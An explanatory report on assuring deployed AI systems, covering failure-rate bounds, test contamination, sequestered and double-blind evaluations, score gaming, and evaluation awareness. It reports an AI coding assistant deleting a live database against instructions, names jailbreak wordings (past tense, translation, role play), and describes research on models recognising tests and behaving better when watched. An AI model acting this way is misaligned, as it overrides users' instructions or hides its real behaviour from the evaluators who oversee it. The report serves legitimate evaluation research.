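# Assuring the robustness of AI systems after deployment: held-out tests, monitoring, red teaming and provider diversity

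## What does it mean for a deployed AI system to be robust, and why is a test before release not enough?

The robustness of an AI system is how well it keeps performing acceptably when its inputs, conditions or users differ from those its developers built and tested it on, including when someone attacks it. Most developers now test a system before they release it, but those tests run in a controlled setting on cases chosen in advance. Real use goes on for months or years, with whatever users and requests arrive, and some systems that did well in testing have failed in use. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several such failures, including a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database against explicit instructions and New York City's official chatbot, which gave business owners illegal advice.

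An online retailer might use a customer-service assistant that can issue refunds without a human's approval. The retailer buys access to a language model from a supplier, writes instructions that set out the refund policy, and connects the model to the order database and a payment tool. A filter screens out abusive messages. The deployed system is the model together with its instructions, tools, filters, software and users, as it runs in real work. Most published test scores measure only the model. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), that benchmarks, the most common kind of AI test, do not cover many of the situations that arise once a model is part of a larger system. If the retailer's database team switches from British to American dates, for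 example, the assistant may start refunding orders that are months too old, even though the model has not changed.

Robustness is easily confused with reliability and resilience. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of a framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is now revising, takes its definitions from international standards. It defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions, and resilience as the ability to withstand unexpected events and return to normal afterwards. Robustness, unlike reliability, covers performance under varying conditions. For example, an assistant is reliable if it applies the refund policy correctly all spring for the English-speaking customers its testers had in mind. To be robust, it would also have to apply the policy correctly in December, to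 customers who write in Polish, and to customers who lie.

Testers can measure part of this. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 language models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, through a simulated airline help desk where the assistant changes bookings, processes cancellations and pays refunds. They divided each model's success rate under altered conditions by its success rate under normal ones, and capped the result at 1. They altered the conditions by making tools fail at random, changing the names and formats of the data that tools return, and rewording the instructions. The tool failures and format changes had little effect on most models. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning hurt some models far more than others. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common breach of the rules for every model.

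However, an assistant can score a perfect 1 on this ratio while handling only 40 of every 100 requests correctly, as long as that rate stays the same no matter how customers word them. A claim of robustness therefore needs a minimum level of performance (the "acceptably" in the definition) as well as a comparison. The experiment also left out deliberate attacks.

Assurance is evidence and argument that justify confidence in a stated claim about a system. The term comes from accountancy, and the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* uses it to mean the process of measuring, evaluating and communicating something about a system. The claim needs to be precise enough for a tester to check, such as "on our British shop's traffic, the assistant pays a forbidden refund in fewer than one request in a thousand" rather than "the assistant is safe".

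### What changes after release

The refund assistant can stop working well because the system changes. The supplier may replace the model with a newer version, or the retailer may rewrite the instructions, add a tool for issuing vouchers, or move its orders to another database. Rao and colleagues collected remarks from participants in CAISI's workshops, who described the difficulty of adapting to vendors' rapid releases and of making sure they can monitor a new feature before they switch it on. A test result applies strictly only to the version tested. After an update, the retailer can argue that the new version resembles the old one, but it has no trials of the new version.

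The surroundings can change while the software stays the same. The retailer might open in another country, or a courier might go bankrupt and thousands of people ask about parcels that will never come. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) adds that users change their behaviour in response to a system's outputs, and that unintended uses appear. For example, customers who find the assistant quicker than the telephone line will start to bring it warranty claims and legal threats.

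Attackers also adapt to the system's defences. For example, someone finds a wording that gets a refund on goods they never bought and posts it on a forum. Unlike an ordinary newcomer, an attacker looks at the defence first, and if the retailer blocks one wording, the attacker tries another. There is no sharp line, though, between a fraudster and a customer who has merely learned which complaints get paid. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from a security company's research lab, cites published attacks that got past models' refusals by putting a request into the past tense, translating it, encoding it or wrapping it in role play.

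These changes also compound one another. A new voucher tool gives thieves something new to steal, and a rush of unfamiliar customers makes the thieves harder to detect.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose none of that happens, and the assistant, its customers and their honesty all stay as they were on the day of the test. A test still proves less than people tend to assume. Language models can give different results for the same request on different occasions, so it makes sense to speak of a probability of failure. Call it *p*, per request. If the trials are independent, the chance that *n* of them in a row all come out clean is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only one time in twenty:

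$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the true failure rate were any higher than that, a clean result would have been a less than one-in-twenty stroke of luck.

The rule comes from medicine. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to use it when reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths, and recommended it for series of more than 30 patients. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists use it for side effects that no patient in a trial suffered, because a drug may still cause an effect that did not appear in its trials.

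To turn the bound into a number of incidents, multiply it by the volume of use. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) sets out the same step for measured failure rates. With a million refund requests a day, the sums look like this:

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Failures a day at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 3% | 30,000 |
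| 520 | 0.57% | 5,700 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

If an assistant handles a million requests a day, a thousand trials without a wrong refund are still consistent with as many as 3,000 wrong refunds a day, though the true number might be zero. An assistant that fails once in a thousand requests, or about 1,000 times a day, would pass the thousand-trial test without an error 37% of the time. Very rare failures require an impractical number of trials. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives about three billion as the number of clean runs needed to support a failure rate of one in a billion.

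The test is still worth running, as Kaur argues, and the arithmetic supports this where failures are common. With 299 trials, a system that fails 1% of the time has less than a one in twenty chance of passing without a failure, and seven of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined are big enough. A retailer that skipped the test could launch an assistant that gets one refund in ten wrong. But clean trials alone cannot prove, at any sensible price, that a rare and ruinous failure will not happen. How much that matters depends on the failure. The retailer could accept 3,000 mistaken refunds of £10 as a business expense, but could not accept sending 3,000 customers' bank details to strangers.

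The 3/*n* rule also assumes independent trials, and test sets rarely supply them. Writers of tests tend to take a few templates and vary them, so that an assistant which handles one variant correctly will probably handle its siblings too. Suppose the retailer's 1,000 trials are 40 scenarios in 25 wordings each, with a modest correlation of 0.1 between results within a scenario. The standard correction, which Kaur applies to AI tests, divides the count by 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1, or 3.4. That leaves the equivalent of about 294 independent trials, and the bound rises to roughly 1%, or 10,000 bad refunds a day. (Kaur warns that feeding the reduced count back into the formula gives only an approximation.)

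Worse, the bound applies to real use only if the trials resemble real use. For example, if the assistant fails whenever a customer attaches a photographed receipt, and the test contains no photographs, even a billion clean trials put no limit on the failure rate in a month when most customers attach one. Kaur makes the same general point and offers some evidence that test prompts differ from real ones. Prompts in two widely used public sets of harmful requests resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 queries from actual chatbot users. However, those queries were ordinary traffic, which a set of attacks should not resemble, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare the test prompts with.

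A test before release can have too few queries or the wrong ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) partly addresses the first problem. Evaluations use hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. The researchers estimate how likely each test query is to produce a failure if asked repeatedly, rather than recording only whether it produced one. They then extrapolate from the riskiest queries to a much larger number. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. The method is useful but rough, and it assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same source. The researchers acknowledge that even data from a trial launch will not capture changes over time.

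The average failure rate matters very little against an adversary. A weakness that one random request in a million would trigger does little harm until somebody finds it, but that person may then be able to trigger it with nearly every request.

### Measuring after release

Rao and colleagues give three reasons for measuring an AI system after deployment, a period which for them begins when the system goes into at least partial working operation:

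- to confirm that the system operates reliably and as expected in real conditions;
- to track outputs that nobody foresaw, and drift, a change over time in the inputs or in the relation between inputs and right answers that can lower performance;
- to find unexpected consequences of putting the system into new or changing contexts.

For the retailer, the first of these supplies the link to real use that the 3/*n* bound lacks, because real requests are by definition representative of real use. Tracking drift would detect the photographed receipts. The search for unexpected consequences includes effects beyond the assistant's own answers, such as staff who stop looking at large refunds because the assistant has been right for months. Another concern, which Rao and colleagues mention in passing, is that some models can detect when they are being evaluated and may behave differently.

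Rao and colleagues base their case on three workshops in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and on a review of 87 papers. This evidence shows what practitioners think and have encountered, but it doesn't measure how much harm monitoring prevents. Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories, but they say that best practices and validated methods are still at an early stage. Software engineers were monitoring running programs long before the present generation of AI, but their tools cover only a small part of what today's AI systems need.

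Monitoring, one of four methods an operator can use, means any measurement of the system in real use, from counting refunds to having staff re-check a sample of conversations. It is the most direct way to notice that the system's surroundings have changed, and it can also expose a bad update. It is less effective at detecting competent fraud, which looks like an honest refund in the logs.

A held-out test uses questions that the developer has not seen and cannot train on. If the retailer runs one after every update, it can reveal that the update has made the assistant worse. It will detect changes in the conditions the assistant works in only if somebody keeps writing new questions.

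Red teaming is a deliberate search for failures by people or programs acting as adversaries. It addresses the threat from attackers, who look for rare weaknesses that random trials would miss. Attackers keep learning, so a red team's findings quickly become outdated.

Provider diversity means using models or services from more than one supplier. It does more to limit the damage from failures than to detect them. If one supplier's update breaks the assistant, the retailer can switch to the other supplier. The retailer can also require two models to agree before it issues a large refund, which may stop some mistakes and some fraud. This check helps only to the extent that the models make different errors, because if both misread a receipt in the same way, both will approve the refund.

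## How does a held-out test work, and what does a good score show?

Held-out tests exist because models can remember published questions. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the web. When a researcher publishes a test, its questions become part of that text, often along with worked answers that other people post. This leak of test material into a model's training, called contamination, makes the model's score overstate its ability.

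This can happen without anyone cheating. The retailer's testers might put their thousand refund conversations online for other shops to use, and the conversations could end up in the training data for the supplier's next model. That model could then score perfectly on the test and still pay refunds on a kind of forged receipt that the test doesn't include. To prevent this, the supplier would have to find and remove every copy from the training data, including translations and forum posts that quote only part of a conversation.

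Leaks seem to be common. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) interpret a 2024 study of 31 language models as finding strong evidence of leaks in about half of them. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces but none of ten recent ones. The samples are small, but differences in difficulty would not easily explain a gap that wide.

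Questions can also leak while a test is running. A model with web access may look up the answers. A tester who uses a developer's API, the connection through which outside software sends requests to a model, must send the full text of every question to the developer's computers.

### What contamination does to a score

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect directly in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*. They trained small language models from scratch on web text to which they had added copies of the MATH test, a set of 5,000 competition problems with written solutions. They trained one model for each combination of five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and nine numbers of copies, from zero to 3,162. The models had to write out solutions, whereas most earlier experiments of this kind used multiple-choice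 questions.

With ten copies or fewer, the models solved barely more problems than uncontaminated models did. At around 100 copies, their scores rose sharply to the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed only the numbers, the scores fell back to the level of the uncontaminated models. The contaminated models had memorised solutions without learning any mathematics they could apply elsewhere.

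That last result is weaker than it looks, because the uncontaminated models solved at most 0.04% of the reworded problems and so had almost no mathematical skill for the extra practice to improve. A large model that can already solve competition problems might well learn something general from seeing more of them. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments cannot show how memory and real reasoning interact at that scale.

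They also measured loss, which is lower when a model assigns a higher probability to the reference solution. Loss normally falls as developers use more computing power for training, until it levels off at a minimum. The researchers estimated this minimum at 3.594 for clean training data and 0.0347 for data containing 316 copies of the test. A single copy took almost every model below the clean minimum. If the fitted curve holds indefinitely, which is a big assumption, no amount of computing power would have achieved that with clean data. Yet one copy barely changed the number of problems solved, so a leak can clearly affect a model's loss before it inflates the score.

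The reason is that a written answer gives a model many chances to go wrong. The chance of reproducing a memorised solution of *T* tokens (words or pieces of words) depends on the loss $\mathcal{L}_t$ at each token:

$$P(T) = \exp\left(-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_t\right)$$

If the loss were a steady 0.01 per token, a model would reproduce a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution only 2% of the time. In the experiments, the loss usually fell with token position $t$, roughly as $E + A\,t^{-\alpha}$. When $E$ is above zero, the total loss keeps growing, and the model fails to recite a long enough solution. When $E$ is close to zero and $\alpha$ is greater than 1, the total levels off, and the model has a fair chance of reciting a solution of any length.

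If a model's score falls steeply when its temperature is raised, it may have memorised the test answers. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token. When Schaeffer and colleagues raised it from 0 to 1, lightly contaminated models lost about half their score, while the score of heavily contaminated ones fell by a factor of up to 40. These models were small, so the result is not enough to justify relying on this check for a commercial model.

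The researchers then trained their contaminated models further on MATH's separate practice problems. This lowered the test loss for models that had seen fewer than ten copies of the test and raised it for models that had seen more, because these were forgetting the memorised solutions. If the retailer finds that an updated model scores worse on a public test, the model may have become worse at the work, or it may only have forgotten the answers.

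### How testers look for a leak

One method is to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty as those in a public test and see whether the model does worse on them. A well-known early example is GSM1k, from 2024. Researchers at Scale AI, a company that sells training data and tests, wrote about a thousand new school arithmetic problems to match the popular public set GSM8K. Some model families scored several percentage points lower on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time showed little difference.

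A twin test works only if the new questions are as hard as the old ones and there are enough of them. If a model gets about 80% right on two sets of 1,000 questions, a gap of up to 3.5 percentage points could easily be luck. Changing the names and numbers in existing questions takes less work than writing new ones, and it keeps the difficulty roughly constant. For the refund assistant, testers could keep the dispute the same and change the goods, dates and sums.

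Alternatively, the test's makers can write all the questions at once, publish a random half and keep the rest private. Because the split is random, the halves are about equally hard, so if a model does much better on the public half, its developer probably trained it on those questions. The comparison fails if both halves have leaked, since the model will then do equally well on both.

Some test makers also put a canary string, a long random sequence of characters, into every file of a test. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any file that contains it. If a model can complete the string when given its first part, it has almost certainly trained on one of those files. Failure to complete it proves very little, because someone may have copied the questions to another site without the string, or the string may have appeared too rarely in the training data for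 the model to memorise it.

All these methods detect a leak after it has happened, when the test may already be useless. The alternative is to keep developers from ever receiving the questions.

### NIST's sequestered tests

NIST launched its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) for this purpose in July 2026. In its road map, NIST (2026) invites data providers, who contribute an original dataset that nobody else has access to and a task for models to perform on it, and model providers, who contribute a model. NIST holds both the data and the models, much as it has long done in its tests of face recognition software.

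In the early phases, NIST chooses among the datasets by how easily it can turn them into tests and how useful those tests would be. Model providers sign a participation agreement and join a first-come, first-served queue. NIST runs each model on the blind data and publishes the dataset, task, model name, metric, score and a measure of uncertainty. The data provider learns how leading models do on its own problem without organising a test, and the model provider learns how its model compares with others on identical data, which it never receives. Both have to trust NIST, which promises to protect what they submit as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that is not secret.

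NIST plans four phases. It will first accept a handful of tests and models while it works out its procedures, then a small number chosen for variety, then a large number, and finally a steadily growing collection. It hopes eventually to have hundreds of tasks. It has given no dates for the later phases, which depend on capacity and how many people take part.

The programme started with three tests and results from one model. NIST's *AITE Overview* gives their sizes:

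| Test | What the model does | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum dot control | Classifies images of measurements from tiny semiconductor devices | 641 |
| Human genome variant curation | Judges possible genetic variants from images of small stretches of a genome | 10,000 |
| Public safety event recognition | Spots emergencies in images | 3,000 |

NIST identifies the model only as "Example Model 1", an open-source model from autumn 2025. In the quantum dot test, the model had to give the probabilities that an image showed two dots, one dot or none, and NIST compared these with an expert's label. Its mean squared error was 0.27, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.30. As of mid-August 2026, NIST's *AITE Test Results* still listed only this model's score for the test.

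A held-out score, like any other, is hard to interpret without a baseline, even when the test images are secret. Example Model 1's error was 0.27. If the expert's label always names one of the three states, a program that ignores the image and gives each state a probability of one third has an error of 0.22 when the scorer averages the squared errors over the states, and 0.67 when the scorer adds them up. Example Model 1 therefore did worse than this program by the first convention and much better by the second.

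The published interval improves on a bare score, but readers need to know which uncertainty it covers. Jamison (2026), in *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, describes a distinction that NIST drew in February between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy across similar questions in general. If a model that always gives the same answers gets 80 out of 100 questions right, its accuracy on those questions is exactly 80%. The estimate for similar questions in general is also 80%, but give or take about eight points.

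Even the wider interval applies only to similar questions. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page warns that nobody should expect a model to perform similarly on new data and tasks, and the retailer could not judge how a model would handle refunds from its skill with quantum dots. As a data provider, the retailer could offer NIST a set of refund disputes. That would give it a clean comparison of models but would not test its own deployed system.

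### Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

AITE depends on developers being willing to hand over their models. Companies guard the weights (the numbers that training produces) of their best models because anyone who has them has a copy of the model. Trask and colleagues know of no case in which an outside tester received a leading model's weights in readable form so that a test could stay secret. Testers therefore usually send their questions to the company and rely on its promise not to log them.

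In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a test in which neither side had to hand over its secrets in readable form. Google DeepMind's partners were OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software; the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit evaluator; MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI tests; and the Singapore AI Safety Institute.

The method relies on a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts. Even the cloud company that owns the machine cannot read the encryption key. The chip also calculates a fingerprint of the software running inside the enclave, which changes if anyone alters the software. It signs the fingerprint with a key derived from secret numbers burned into the chip at the factory. Anyone can check the signature using certificates the manufacturer publishes, a process called attestation.

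In outline, Trask and colleagues' procedure runs as follows:

1. The developer gathers the weights and the code that runs the model, and the tester gathers the questions and the grading code.
2. One of them rents a machine with an enclave and starts the agreed software. This gives that party the power to switch the machine off, but no other privilege.
3. Each side obtains the signed fingerprint and compares it with that of the software it expects.
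4. If their code has to fit together closely, each side can share a dummy version of its model or test for the other to practise on.
5. Both upload their material to the enclave, with any secret passages of code blacked out.
6. Each side reads what it can of the other's code and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the test and releases the result to whichever side, or sides, they have agreed on.

A passage of blacked-out code could in principle copy the questions and send them to the developer. The researchers respond that even a secret program consists of ordinary operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, and only their arrangement is secret. Software in the enclave checks that the hidden passages use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out, so the tester can accept code without being able to read it.

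AVERI used this set-up to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, on questions from AILuminate, MLCommons's safety test. The questions came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and they covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The Singapore institute ran its own private questions about harmful content in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, an earlier trial in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute) had used only the old public model GPT-2 and part of a public biology dataset.

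Even if everyone follows the procedure perfectly, both sides must trust that the chip's manufacturer has kept its keys safe, that the closed software at the lowest level of the chip is sound, and that the manufacturer will not collude with the cloud company. They also rely on the open software having no security flaw that its reviewers missed.

The pilot required more trust than that, as Trask and colleagues report. Rewriting Gemini to use only open-source components was too much work, so the pilot ran some Google code that outsiders could not inspect or check against the approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly to confirm its fingerprint, because each build uses private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

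Google therefore owned the model, ran the cloud and took part in verifying the enclave. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google cannot see the tester's prompts, but this depends partly on Google's own code and services. The enclave is still much better than a promise not to keep logs, because prompts can be logged by accident, whereas getting them out of the enclave would probably take deliberate effort or a serious bug.

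The procedure also has no step that compares the uploaded weights with those Google uses to serve its customers. A tester needs separate evidence that the two are the same before drawing conclusions about the public product.

The pilot produced no public safety score. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), a newsletter, reports that AVERI graded the answers from its run and gave Google a confidential report. The pilot therefore provides evidence about the method but almost none about Gemini.

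Trask and colleagues name legal agreements and code review as the main obstacle to wider use of the method. Citing measurements by the chipmaker NVIDIA, they say it adds less than 5% to the computing required. The pilot ran on a single graphics processor, while the largest models need many machines working together. In March, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), from the US government agency NIST, announced a joint research agreement on testing AI while models, data or questions stay confidential.

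### How scores give a secret test away

An enclave can hide a test's questions, but someone eventually learns the scores, and a developer who sees enough scores can fit a model to the test without seeing the questions.

The simplest way to inflate a score is to submit many versions and report the best. Truong and colleagues cite a report that Meta tested 27 versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between the answers of anonymous models, and published only the strongest. Suppose a developer submits 27 equally good versions to a secret test of 1,000 questions, and each version has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly. By chance, their scores will vary around 50% with a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points. If the versions' results are independent, the best score will on average be about 53%, and the developer can report a three-point improvement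 even though no version is better than the others.

Combining the scores works even better. Suppose a secret test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a developer has 101 programs that each answer by an arbitrary rule unrelated to the correct answers, such as whether the question contains an even number of e's. Each program will score about half. The developer keeps the programs that scored above half, reverses the answers of those that scored below half, and builds a final program that takes a majority vote of all 101. That program will score about 60% on the test. With 1,001 arbitrary programs, the final program would score about 79%. On a new set of questions, either final program would score about 50%.

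Few developers would do this deliberately, but a team that spends a year adjusting its model and keeping each change that raises the score is doing a milder version of it, perhaps in good faith.

Testers can limit the number of submissions, or publish rounded scores so that small changes do not show. Kaggle competitions give entrants feedback from one part of the data and decide the final ranking on another. In the double-blind design, code runs only when both sides approve it, so the tester can refuse repeated attempts. A tester with a large stock of questions can also draw a new random sample for each submission. Truong and colleagues review economic models in which this kind of randomness or secrecy discourages gaming. The conclusions depend on the assumptions, however, and openness can work better when developers respond to a known test by making real improvements.

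### Secret or open?

Keeping a test secret helps stop developers from tailoring their systems to it, but also makes its mistakes harder for outsiders to find. During their experiments, Schaeffer and colleagues found that a widely used open-source program for running tests marked only about 70% of MATH's own reference solutions as correct. They were able to spot the fault and help fix it because the program and the solutions were public. In a secret test, a similar fault could distort scores for years.

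Outsiders also can't tell whether a secret test is relevant. A test presented as a measure of general intelligence might consist mostly of programming questions. The test's makers may also have a conflict of interest. Truong and colleagues point out that Scale AI runs private leaderboards and produces training data for clients, so a client's model may have been trained on tasks that resemble the secret ones.

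One proposal is to keep a test's content private and make its design public. The content is the questions, answer key and scoring rules. The design is what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does. The precedent is the SAT, the American university entrance exam, whose owner keeps current questions confidential but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict students' later grades. Stanford's HELM, a public collection of tests, also has an open design, but it publishes nearly all its questions, which exposes it to contamination.

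Truong and colleagues also describe the two positions that theirs falls between. Advocates of full openness argue that keeping any part of a test hidden favours people with inside access, and that testers should deal with contamination by constantly adding new questions. Others would keep everything secret, because they think models can memorise almost anything and that a trustworthy score matters more than letting outsiders repeat the test. Truong and colleagues support their compromise with economic theory and five case studies, but no experiment has compared the three approaches. Outsiders also could not use the published specifications to find a wrong answer in a secret answer key.

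An independent auditor could find that wrong answer. The auditor would sign a confidentiality agreement, read the questions, check a sample of the marking and publish a verdict. The public would then have to trust the auditor, and each additional person who reads the questions could leak them.

With delayed release, the tester retires a set of questions after, say, a year and publishes it. Anyone can then check it for errors, but by that time people may have bought or approved systems based on the scores.

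Either way, the tester needs a supply of new questions. MLCommons built AILuminate with reserve questions so that it could rotate them, which is why AVERI had unused ones to work with. Replacing questions regularly is expensive and makes scores harder to compare from year to year, since the new questions may be easier. Testers can put the old and new editions on the same scale by repeating some old questions, but those are the most likely to have leaked.

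DualChem, a chemistry test that Scale AI developed with CAISSI (called CAISI until autumn 2026), shows why governments may want secret tests anyway. Its 600 questions cover chemistry with both harmless and dangerous uses. A developer who had them could train a model to refuse those 600 and little else. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, says that models overfit to widely distributed tests and that his company held the data out so that people could trust the results.

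Scale tested about 30 models and reports that they generally answered around half the questions correctly, with the best scoring about 67%. With 600 questions, the margin of error on that top score is roughly four percentage points either way. Scale also found that models which recognised a question as potentially dangerous still answered it in most cases. Scale produced these figures itself, and because the questions are secret, outsiders cannot check whether the third of the best model's answers that were marked wrong reflect mistakes by the model or in the answer key. A high score also does not mean that a model is safe, since better answers to these questions may help someone planning a poisoning as much as they help a pharmacist.

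The retailer has a smaller version of the same problem. Last month's refund conversations would be highly relevant test questions, but the supplier's model has already processed them and the supplier may have kept copies. It would be safer for staff to write new disputes modelled on the real ones, keep the answer key in-house, and replace the questions regularly, because each run through the supplier's API exposes them again. A good score would then be decent evidence that this version of the assistant can settle disputes of that kind without having memorised the questions.

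## Does a system behave in use as it did in the test?

Keeping the questions secret stops a model from remembering the answers, but the model may still be able to tell that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. For example, the retailer's staff might write a dispute in which the customer's first message politely gives an order number, a purchase date and a reason for the refund. Real customers rarely do that. If the model notices the difference and therefore applies the refund policy more carefully, the test will make the assistant look better than it is.

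Testers and customers may also use different systems. For example, the retailer might test the assistant with a dummy payment tool that always responds at once. When the real tool responds slowly in December, the assistant tries again and pays the same refund twice.

### How well models recognise tests

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to show a model transcripts and ask which ones come from tests. Kili Technology's *What Meta's Muse Spark Report Reveals About LLM Benchmarks* describes a 2025 experiment of this kind by Needham and colleagues, with transcripts from 61 datasets. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved an AUC of 0.83, which means that if it scored a random test transcript and a random real one, it would rate the test transcript as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

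Researchers also read the reasoning that many models write before they answer, and count how often it mentions a test. This count probably underestimates how often models recognise one. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and that outsiders can see only some of the reasoning text of most commercial models.

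Anyone who has a model's weights can check whether its internal activity differs between test prompts and real ones. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the numbers a network produces while it processes a prompt. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes separated test prompts from real ones in all six open models examined, with an AUC above 0.7 at each model's best layer. This shows that the models contain information that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt, but they may not use it.

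These methods can give very different results for the same model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared how OpenAI's GPT-5.2 behaved in real use and in several standard tests. Some of the tests measured alignment by looking for behaviour such as deception or cheating, and others measured capability in areas such as mathematics and programming.

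| Measure | Real use | Alignment tests | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second copy of the model, when asked, calls the transcript a test | 5.4% | 99.99–100% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% | 0% |
| The model's reasoning discusses how others will grade or oversee it | 0.12% | 62–76% | 0.8–29% |

The second copy read each full transcript and answered a direct question about it. The first row therefore shows what GPT-5.2 can infer, which may be more than it detected while doing the task. Most of its mistakes about real use involved people who were trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with homework.

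Two of the capability tests were private, but the second copy still recognised 98.9% of the transcripts from one and 99.5% from the other. Its reasoning suggested it relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". A model can therefore recognise a test from its format even when the questions are secret.

Muse Spark, the model behind the Meta AI assistant, is the best-known recent case. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (April 2026) reports that the model had the highest rate of evaluation awareness that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had observed. According to Kili Technology, 19.8% of samples from public tests and 2.0% of samples from Meta's internal tests included reasoning by the model that it was probably being tested.

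Kili Technology, which sells custom tests, attributes most of this tenfold gap to the model never having seen the internal tests. That may be right, but the two groups of tests may also have covered different subjects. Meta reports that Muse Spark almost never mentioned a test during Meta's internal evaluations of dangerous capabilities, but did so more often in some alignment evaluations. OpenAI's private tests show that unfamiliar questions can still be easy to recognise as a test.

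A model that often mentions tests isn't necessarily the best at recognising them. When Meta prompted models to identify tests, Muse Spark scored 42.9 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90.4.

### Whether models act on it

Suppose the refund assistant breaks the policy in a fraction $f$ of real requests. It recognises a share $r$ of test cases as tests, and in a share $b$ of those it behaves perfectly because it has recognised them. The failure rate in the test will then be

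$$f_{\text{test}} = f\,(1 - rb)$$

If $r$ is 19.8%, as in the Muse Spark figure, and $b$ is 100%, the test will show about 80% of the real failure rate. A retailer could tolerate that error. But 19.8% counts only the cases in which the model wrote down its suspicion. If $r$ is really 99%, a system that fails once in a hundred real requests could fail only once in ten thousand test cases. If $b$ is zero, recognition does not distort the measured failure rate. The formula also assumes that the model is equally likely to recognise every case. It may be more likely to recognise scenarios that testers designed to tempt it, which would make the distortion worse.

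Several experiments suggest that $b$ is above zero for some models. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values biased their answers, then repeated the experiment with a sentence at the top of every prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation. The sentence greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models tried. However, a model may take such a sentence as an instruction to be careful, which is different from working out for itself that it is taking a test.

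Researchers can also directly change a model's internal representation of being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites experiments by Abdelnabi and Salem in which strengthening or weakening this representation changed how often a model complied with harmful requests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a related experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in the test as it did with real users. This shows that the adjustment can work on a model with a deliberately trained habit, but not how common such habits are.

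Other results suggest that many models behave much the same whether or not they think they are being watched or tested. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Sheshadri and colleagues on the compliance gap, the difference between how often a model complies with requests when it believes its developer is watching and how often it complies when it does not. The gap was above 1% in only five of 25 models. Knecht and colleagues found that a reasoning model's mention of a test has little effect on its behavior.

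These findings may be compatible. A study that compares runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it does not will miss any effect of unstated awareness, because the comparison group includes runs in which the model is aware of the test but does not say so. Models also differ. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports a finding by Nayan and colleagues that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities that vary independently.

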